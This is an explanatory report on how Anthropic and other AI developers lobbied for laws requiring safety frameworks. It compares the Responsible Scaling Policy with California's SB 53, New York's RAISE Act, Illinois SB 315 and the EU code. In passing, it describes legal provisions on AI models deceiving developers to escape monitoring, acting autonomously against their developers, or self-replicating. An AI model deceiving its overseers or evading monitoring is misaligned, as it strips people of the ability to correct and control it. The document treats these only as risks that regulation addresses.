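# AI developers lobbying governments to require safety frameworks like their own

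## What are safety frameworks, and what could explain their spread?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states how it will test its models for catastrophic risks and which safeguards it will apply based on the results. The companies that publish them are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have since published their own under other names. No law required the first frameworks, and companies could write and change them as they pleased.

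That has begun to change. California's frontier AI law has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of the emerging American rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) notes that in the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a framework and send the regulator each update.

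Anthropic had asked governments for rules of this kind, and other leading developers later did the same. It is not obvious why a company would want its own rules to bind its competitors, or that the lobbying made much difference. Frameworks were spreading before these laws took effect, perhaps because companies copied one another or did what governments asked.

### Inside the first Responsible Scaling Policy

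Anthropic (2023) limited its policy to catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy centres on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are still too unreliable to be useful, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its current model, at this level. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. A capability threshold is a point like this, at which a dangerous ability calls for stated safeguards. Anthropic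 left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level requires two sets of safeguards. Containment measures are required for possessing a model. At ASL-3, they consist mostly of security good enough that criminal groups are unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Deployment measures cover use of the model by customers or Anthropic's own staff. For instance, Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model only if experts had spent dozens of hours per topic trying to get help from it with causing a catastrophe, and had failed.

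The testing schedule is meant to prevent a model from passing a danger threshold unnoticed between tests. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in technique), and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It also aimed to design the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold. A model that just misses triggering one test could therefore grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5. This calculation assumes that dangerous abilities grow smoothly with computing power and that testers can find them, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

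If a model triggers a test and the safeguards for the higher level exist, Anthropic applies them and continues training. If they do not exist, it pauses training and checks whether the test overestimated the danger. If the danger is real, training resumes only once the containment measures are in place. Anthropic also promised to delay releases until the deployment measures were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

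The pause was the policy's most striking promise, but it had limits from the start. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's own governing bodies. Nobody outside the company could enforce the policy. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026.

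### One threshold, worked through

The if-then structure is easiest to see in the later version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A model crosses the policy's CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

Suppose Anthropic trains a model with five times the effective compute of the last one it fully tested. A fourfold increase is enough to count as "notably more capable", so the new model goes through a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic must show that the model is comfortably below the capability threshold, or else act as though it had crossed. If testers cannot rule out that the model would guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen, the ASL-3 safeguards apply. Anthropic may then release the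 model once it has checked that its protections hold up against people who persistently try to misuse the model, that its security would stop thieves who lack a state's resources, and that the model has not reached the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

Other companies have set similar thresholds, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, refers to a person with only introductory biology experience. The idea is the same but the wording differs, and OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, a baseline absent from Anthropic's definition.

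METR named twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also counted twelve in March 2026, with Anthropic the first and 11 others following. Zhu also used twelve in September 2026, but selected developers by what they published after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, so newcomers could be missing.

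The twelve frameworks differ more than their shared label suggests. According to METR, all of them describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only eight state conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not use capability thresholds, which are the basis of Anthropic's policy.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that companies adopted frameworks because respected rivals had them. This process, *emulation*, doesn't require governments to be involved. After a leading developer publishes a framework, customers, recruits and journalists start to treat having one as a sign that a developer is serious, and a competitor without one begins to look careless. The competitor's staff then read the existing frameworks and write something similar.

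Under *government brokering*, officials become worried about AI for reasons of their own, decide that companies should have frameworks, and then invite or press companies to publish them, or set a date for doing so. The companies go along because a voluntary promise is less of a burden than a law, or because they want to stay on good terms with the government. At the Seoul summit, for example, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and METR records four more joining later.

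*Lobbying by a leader* involves the most steps. An early adopter takes on a framework and its burdens, presents it to officials as proof that such rules are workable, and asks them to expect the same of everyone. The officials are persuaded, or at least find a ready-made text convenient, and turn the practice into a public expectation or a legal duty. Rivals then comply with it. To a rival, this last step looks the same as government brokering. The two explanations differ in where the officials got the idea and whether they would have acted without the leader.

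The three accounts predict different traces:

| Evidence | Emulation | Government brokering | Lobbying by a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | A respected developer; rivals follow at scattered dates | Officials; company frameworks bunch around summits and deadlines | The leader, then officials, then rivals |
| Who contacted whom | Companies talk to each other, or just read each other's documents | Officials approach companies | The leader approaches officials before they approach its rivals |
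| Whose wording spread | The leader's terms pass straight into rivals' frameworks | Terms from official texts pass into company frameworks, the leader's included | The leader's terms appear in official texts first and in rivals' frameworks afterwards |
| Who held out | Companies indifferent to the leader's reputation | Companies that governments did not invite or could not reach | Rivals that opposed the leader's proposal, until officials insisted |

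Reluctant companies are in some ways the most useful evidence, because if they adopt a framework anyway, they are presumably not imitating anyone. Meta declined to sign the European code of practice, but it must still demonstrate compliance with the underlying AI Act by other adequate means (METR, 2026). This is evidence that a legal duty can reach a reluctant company, but it doesn't show who persuaded the European Union to impose that duty.

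### Why the explanations are hard to separate

All three explanations predict that documents resembling Anthropic's will appear after Anthropic's. Resemblance and order are also the easiest things to observe, so the same evidence can support any of the three. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents the twelve frameworks as following the Seoul summit, which suggests brokering, but the first RSP predates the summit by eight months. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, which suggests emulation, but they mention this only in passing and compare no texts. They also describe the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is consistent with lobbying but doesn't establish it, since a legislature can borrow a text without being lobbied to.

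Anthropic's own statements do not help much either, because the company hoped safety frameworks would spread by every route at once. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a short response to the British government's promotion of such frameworks, praised that advocacy, said that the company would like all frontier developers to adopt them, and expressed hope that adoption would start a "race to the top" among competitors. A year into the RSP, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called such policies a prototype for regulation. These statements are good evidence of what Anthropic wanted, but they don't show whether a rival or an official acted because of them.

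Anthropic credited the first RSP to the spirit of work by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, now called METR, and to policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the European Union and the United States. METR says that it introduced the concept. In *Published company policies*, its index of safety frameworks, it offers sample drafts and help to any developer that wants them. So if two companies use the same phrase, one may have copied the other, or both may have taken it from METR, which is neither a rival nor a government.

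Company and government texts were similar enough early on that *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, could assess Anthropic's RSP against British government guidance on the same practice, "responsible capability scaling". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, finds that the Seoul commitments and later laws converge on much the same elements, including risk assessment, risk mitigation and publication of the plan. More general similarities like these will not show which explanation is right. It would help to have dated contacts between companies and governments, early drafts, or distinctive wording with only one plausible source.

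The explanations can also be true together. A company might write a framework because it made a promise at a government summit in Seoul, and then fill it with ideas from a rival's framework, the RSP.

### Adoption, content and permanence

Lobbying might have led a rival to publish its first framework (adoption), changed what the framework contains (content), or made the framework hard to abandon later (permanence). If a company had a framework before anyone lobbied for a law, that lobbying cannot explain why the company adopted one, but the other two effects remain possible.

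The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. All five were already on METR's list in December 2025, so the deadlines can at most have changed the content of their frameworks. The institute found that the frameworks still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

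Permanence is the weakest point of a voluntary framework. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact figure should be treated with some caution because a language model did the first round of coding, no second human coded independently, and a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment counted as a weakening. The overall direction is still clear. Emulation does little to prevent this weakening, since a company that adopted a framework to match a respected rival can relax it when the rival does. A law can keep a framework in place after enthusiasm for it has gone, so lobbying for a law could matter a great deal to permanence even if it did nothing for adoption.

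How much it matters depends on the kind of law. A *transparency duty* requires a company to publish its framework and test results but lets the company decide what its safeguards are. California's law, SB 53, is mainly of this type. A California Assembly committee analysis called its approach "very light-touch", and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. SB 53 makes it difficult for a company to have no framework, and it requires the company to comply with what it has published. But a company can fairly easily weaken its framework, because it may revise the text as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days of a material change.

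*Blocking power* is the legal authority of a government or court to stop a model from being released or used. *Preemption* occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. A single bill can include both. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a draft federal bill that would let the Department of Commerce ask a judge to halt a dangerous model and would override some state AI laws. Such a bill could strengthen a rival's duties in one respect and remove them in another, depending on which state laws it overrode.

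## What did the early adopters ask of governments in 2023 and 2024?

Leading AI developers asked for binding rules before any of them had published a safety framework. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Later that month Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, called for licensing of highly capable models. But Google told the US Commerce Department in June that it preferred oversight by existing regulators in their own sectors, guided by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to a single new AI regulator.

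Licensing gives a government strong power to block companies, because they cannot go ahead without permission. Altman's proposal would have given the government far more control than a duty to publish a framework would, although it was only a broad idea and not a draft law.

### Compulsory tests, before the first framework

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023, two months before the company published its RSP. His main worry was biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could supply the specialised knowledge that an attacker could not find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei (2023) reported in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that the models could supply some of this knowledge, but incompletely and unreliably. He thought there was a substantial risk that models would supply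 all of it within two to three years.

Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply chain for chips and trained models, to fund research on how to measure dangerous abilities, and to set up a "testing and auditing regime". New models would have to pass safety tests during development and before release, much as cars and aeroplanes do. Several companies, including Anthropic, had just promised the White House that they would run such tests, and Amodei suggested that legislation could make them mandatory for all models. He suggested NIST as the overseer. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and said that this "may be a necessary outcome".

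Anthropic's first major request to Congress was for outside standards that a model could fail, and it didn't mention companies writing their own. This doesn't quite fit the simplest version of lobbying by a leader, in which the framework comes before the request. The two seem to have developed together. Amodei later said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP for three months. If those were the months before its publication in September, he was already drafting it when he testified.

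### A prototype for regulation

The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies ahead of its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. In his speech there, published as *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said that policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want governments to copy the RSP into law, since it was a first attempt and "almost certainly imperfect". Instead, companies would improve the general idea by using it, while governments would take the best parts of each company's policy and build testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight.

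In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), ARC Evals, now METR, described in more detail how company policies could lead to law. It predicted that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, while the companies learned which tests and safeguards worked in practice. Regulators could eventually draw on these tested methods and hire people who had used them. ARC Evals thought outsiders would probably demand higher standards than the companies had set themselves.

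METR also said explicitly that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. It reworded its passage on regulation in October 2023, after readers worried that people would think METR was presenting RSPs as a good substitute for law.

Paul Christiano, whose work had helped inspire the RSP, went further in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), writing that a sufficiently competent state would regulate AI immediately. He did not expect every company to make voluntary commitments, or the commitments to have adequate oversight, and he thought the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to offer. But he believed voluntary policies made good regulation more likely. They would give legislators information about what companies could already do, give critics something specific to attack, and make it more respectable to say that AI development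 needs serious precautions.

This case for RSPs depends heavily on a prediction about politics. Christiano said he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought the policies made regulation harder. He also said he was no expert on the question and was relying partly on his impression of what people with more policy experience believed.

### Would voluntary policies delay stronger rules?

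Andrea Miotti, who worked at the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, wanted governments at Bletchley to reject voluntary scaling policies as a response to the risk of human extinction. Miotti (2023) argued in *Taking control* that these policies reverse the usual burden of proof. A nuclear operator has to show that a plant is safe before running it, but under a scaling policy a developer may continue until tests show that its model is dangerous. He also objected that nobody outside the company enforces the policy, and that the company may set it aside if it decides that a reckless competitor is the greater danger. He proposed a global cap on the computing power used to train a model. Companies below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to provide positive evidence of safety.

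Miotti's criticism was partly unfair to Anthropic. He wrote that RSPs did not need to specify whether a company would pause after finding a dangerous ability, but Anthropic's policy did specify a pause. His complaint about enforcement was accurate, and supporters of RSPs mostly agreed with it.

Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, raised a harder objection, about timing, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). He would have welcomed a law based on an extremely ambitious RSP. But he expected companies to push for a weak version, and policymakers to have trouble telling the two apart, because the differences lay in details and the policies did not put numbers on the risk. Once a weak version was law, there might be little time to strengthen it before dangerous models arrived. Supporters said the first policies would improve. Campos replied that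 this had happened in aviation, for example, but that it had taken decades and many crashes.

Holden Karnofsky, who had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted, conceded that the danger was real. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, wrote that governments might decline to regulate because RSPs existed, or might just write RSPs into law when they should do more. He thought the risk was fairly low. If there were strong political support for tough rules, legislators would treat the companies' policies as a minimum. If there were not, an industry norm of pausing under certain conditions would still be much better than nothing. (Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.)

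Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had already called enacting good RSPs a necessary first step in *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger 2023). Replying under Campos's post, he agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but did not consider this decisive. He expected AI's growing economic importance to create repeated opportunities for legislation, so that a modest early law would make a stronger one easier to pass. One reason to believe this, given by a commenter under Christiano's post, is that governments find it much easier to give an existing regulator more tasks than to abolish it.

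Whether Hubinger or Campos is right depends on how many chances legislators will get to pass a law before models become seriously dangerous. If they get several, Hubinger is probably right that a weak law is better than none, but if they get only one, Campos is right to worry about wasting it. In California, at least, the first chance came quickly, and voluntary policies did not stop a legislator from asking for more than they contained.

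### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to write and implement a "safety and security protocol", which was much like an RSP but would have to meet a legal standard. The developer's testing had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Developers would also have to consider guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The state could sue a developer for large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

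Anthropic did not support this version. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) separated the bill's "safety core" from the rest. It agreed that frontier developers should have a protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it effective. It had already applied its RSP to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company able to train a covered model.

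Anthropic's experience with its RSP also made it wary of letting the state judge what a protocol contained. Its leaders had worked on the RSP for months, and the first launch had still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that the science was too young for fixed standards and that state agencies, which had never built a frontier model, could easily choose the wrong ones. It therefore used the RSP's success as evidence that every developer could manage to have a protocol, but treated the ambiguities as a reason for the government not to specify the contents yet.

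Anthropic proposed replacing state standards with what it called deterrence. If a developer published a protocol with no serious testing for biological weapons and followed it faithfully, the original bill would have let the state sue before anyone was hurt, because the testing did not provide reasonable assurance. Under Anthropic's version, the state would normally have to wait. If a terrorist then used the model to cause a catastrophe, a court would compare the protocol with best practice, and the developer could share liability if the protocol's defects had materially contributed to it. A laptop maker would not be liable in a similar case, but Anthropic argued that AI developers are different because they can train a model to refuse.

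An obvious weakness of this approach is that a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer could pay. A company that would be bankrupted by a disaster that killed a thousand people has little more to fear from one that killed a hundred thousand. Liability also encourages caution only in companies that think a disaster is likely. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, since companies that doubted the risks could choose not to guard against them, at their own peril, but that choice would also put other people at risk.

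The proposal still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred. The state could sue a company that failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, or that made materially false statements about it, and it could act against imminent catastrophic risks. Anthropic also asked for many smaller changes. It wanted to remove a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, which it considered irrelevant to safety, and to remove references to perjury. It also wanted courts to order developers to lock up the weights of a dangerous model rather than delete them, and a state agency to be able to raise the thresholds for covered models so that the law applied to fewer of them.

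The Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill in mid-August. The amendments gave Anthropic some of its main requests and refused others:

| Subject | The bill in July | What Anthropic wanted | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits before harm | Large penalties for protocols below the state's standard | Only for missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols, or imminent catastrophic risk | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill |
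| Frontier Model Division | A new agency to write guidance | No such agency | No such agency, but another agency took over some of its powers and could set binding requirements for auditors |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Not required | Still required |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Still too short for Anthropic |
| Whistleblower protection | Broad, and extended to contractors | Employees only, for false statements or breaches of the protocol | Still too broad for Anthropic |

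Wiener told TechCrunch that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

Anthropic put the amended bill about halfway between its own version and the original. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It particularly valued the duty to be honest, because some companies still had no protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, which it called "a vector for overreach", and it worried that compulsory audits could lose their focus on safety. Campus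 Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reasonably described this as support, though Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should make the rules for frontier AI. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision. Google and Meta also objected to the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that it would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. In a letter released by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), several members of Congress wrote that the bill's basic design still had "substantial problems" after the amendments.

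OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with Altman's testimony from the year before, because a licensing agency would have had more power over OpenAI than California would have had under the amended SB 1047. OpenAI could say that it had always wanted national rules, and it is sensible to prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. But in August 2024 Congress was not close to passing such a law, so choosing federal law over SB 1047 meant waiting in practice. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that federal action would be best in theory but probably would not come in time.

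The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic had raised neither concern and had wanted the law to cover only the largest models, so Wiener's concessions to the company did nothing to meet the governor's stated objections.

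### The case for targeted regulation

In an October 2024 essay, a month after the veto, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months because models were improving faster than legislatures usually move. In a year, the best models had gone from solving about 2% of a set of real software problems to solving 49%. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the top score had risen to 77%, close to the 81% that human experts scored.

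The essay named three elements of a good law. One was *transparency*, which meant that companies would have to publish "RSP-like policies" describing their capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models. Someone would also have a way to check that the companies' statements were true.

Transparency alone lets a company honestly publish a very weak policy, so the next element was *incentives for better practice*. Anthropic was unsure how to solve this problem. Regulators might list the threats that a policy must address and leave the details to companies, or set standards for the policy itself. They could also compare policies and hold companies to account if theirs fell well below the best. Anthropic had suggested further options in the August letter to Newsom, including stronger liability, private regulators with a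 stake in preventing catastrophes, and regulation through insurance.

The last element was *simplicity and focus*. Anthropic feared that burdensome or illogical rules would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes. It had told Newsom that SB 1047's supporters noticed this danger too late. It still preferred a federal law, which could override state laws, with state laws as a backstop if Congress was too slow.

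### Was Anthropic asking for its own framework to become law?

From July 2024, Anthropic asked for a law requiring every frontier developer to have a safety framework of the kind it had pioneered, and by October it was also asking for capability thresholds. Such a law would have required little change in how Anthropic worked.

But Anthropic did not ask governments to require the contents of its RSP, such as the AI Safety Levels, testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or the promise to pause. Under its July proposal, a competitor could have complied with a protocol that never mentioned pausing. Anthropic wanted its competitors to have frameworks, but it was willing to let those frameworks be much weaker than its own, at least until best practices became clearer.

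Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement than Wiener's original bill, and a critic like Campos could reasonably say that this was the weakening he had predicted. But even with Anthropic's amendments, the bill would have let California sue a company for failing to implement its safety policy or for lying about it. That would have been a real constraint on Anthropic, whose RSP nobody outside the company could enforce in 2024, and on every company in the same position.

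In his 2023 testimony, Amodei asked for tests that models must pass before release. A year later, Anthropic opposed letting California enforce a safety standard before harm occurred, arguing that the science was immature. Amodei had said the same about the science in 2023 and had asked for compulsory tests anyway. The letters are consistent with several explanations for the change. Anthropic may have learned from running its RSP how hard it is to write good standards, or it may have trusted a federal body such as NIST more than a new state agency. It may also have found strict rules easier to favour in general than in a bill that might pass.

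Anthropic treated its 2024 position as provisional. It told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and the October essay allowed for standards set by regulators, which the July letter had ruled out. But for the time being, Anthropic preferred disclosure. When Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic endorsed the bill and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

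## How closely do the laws match what Anthropic proposed?

In July 2025, a year after its letter asking for changes to SB 1047, Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*. It proposed an interim step that Congress, a state or another country could adopt, which was to make developers disclose what they were doing. Anthropic still thought it was too early for fixed government standards, and added that test methods go out of date within months.

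### The July 2025 proposal

The rules would cover only the largest developers of the most capable models. Anthropic suggested defining them by some combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. Its example cut-offs were annual revenue of around $100 million, or annual research or capital spending of around $1 billion.

Each developer would write a "Secure Development Framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks. The framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harms and "misaligned model autonomy", which roughly means a model acting on its own in harmful ways its developer did not intend. The developer would publish the framework on its website, with sensitive details removed, and would itself certify that it was complying.

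With each new model, developers would also publish a system card summarising how they tested the model, what they found and which safeguards they applied. They would have to update the card if they substantially revised the model.

Anthropic proposed protecting whistleblowers indirectly, by making it illegal for developers to lie about their compliance with their own frameworks. An employee who exposed such a lie would then be reporting a violation of law, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. When Anthropic summarised the proposal again in December, it added that punishing employees who raise concerns should also be illegal.

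Anthropic already did most of what the laws require. It described the required framework as "akin to" its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The main change for these companies would be that they could no longer withdraw their disclosures as their models became more powerful.

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal was less ambitious than its October 2024 essay, in which it asked companies to publish capability thresholds and looked for ways to push them towards better policies. The proposal's core tenets do not mention thresholds. Policies would improve through minimum standards that could change as experts agree on best practice.

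### The endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. As with SB 1047, it would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also liked that the bill drew on the work of a group of academics and industry experts whom Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The group had recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which Anthropic thought SB 53's disclosure requirements would put into practice.

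Anthropic mainly argued that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with each other. If every large developer had to disclose, none could gain an advantage by stopping.

Anthropic said that the bill's threshold, based only on computing power, could miss some powerful models, that companies should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. It still thought the bill was worth passing as written.

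### What the three state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

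The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

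A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, review it every year and comply with it. The subjects include thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

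Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Without such harm, this clause doesn't require a company to tell the state even if its most dangerous model is stolen. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

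The law forbids retaliation against employees who report serious dangers or violations, but it protects only those whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The public embarrassment of a lawsuit may well matter more to a company than the fine.

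The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and covers the same ten subjects. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must describe their practices "in detail", which California's text does not require, and must report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment cut these penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act has no whistleblower section.

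New York's law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law, which the large developers pay for. The office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's law therefore partly provides the extra detail and the power to update rules that Anthropic found missing from SB 53.

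Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later. Its thresholds, maximum penalties and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents match New York's, and its whistleblower rules largely follow California's.

Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that the other two states have no equivalent requirement. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety, and neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within thirty days of receiving it.

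The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and state whether the company substantially met its duties under the law's framework section, which include following its own framework. The auditor does not have to test the model or judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible, so a company with a lax framework could pass by following it carefully.

### What the European code requires

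The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to face less administrative work than companies that prove compliance in another way, though according to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

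The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

A signatory must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework that sets out tiers of risk, justifies them and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and give the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy within five business days.

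The signatory must then carry out a full risk assessment before release. If the risks are not acceptable by its own criteria, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market. The deadlines for reporting incidents include two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

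The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement for models already on the market starts in 2027. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

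In the table, the RSP column describes version 2.2, in force for most of 2025.

| | RSP in 2025 | July 2025 proposal | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | Public by choice | Public, with self-certification | Must publish and follow | Must publish in detail and follow | Must publish and follow from 2028 | Must be state of the art; regulator gets the full text |
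| **Thresholds chosen by the company** | Yes | Not in the core tenets | Yes, and must describe them | Yes, and must describe them in detail | Yes, and must describe them | Yes, and must justify its risk tiers |
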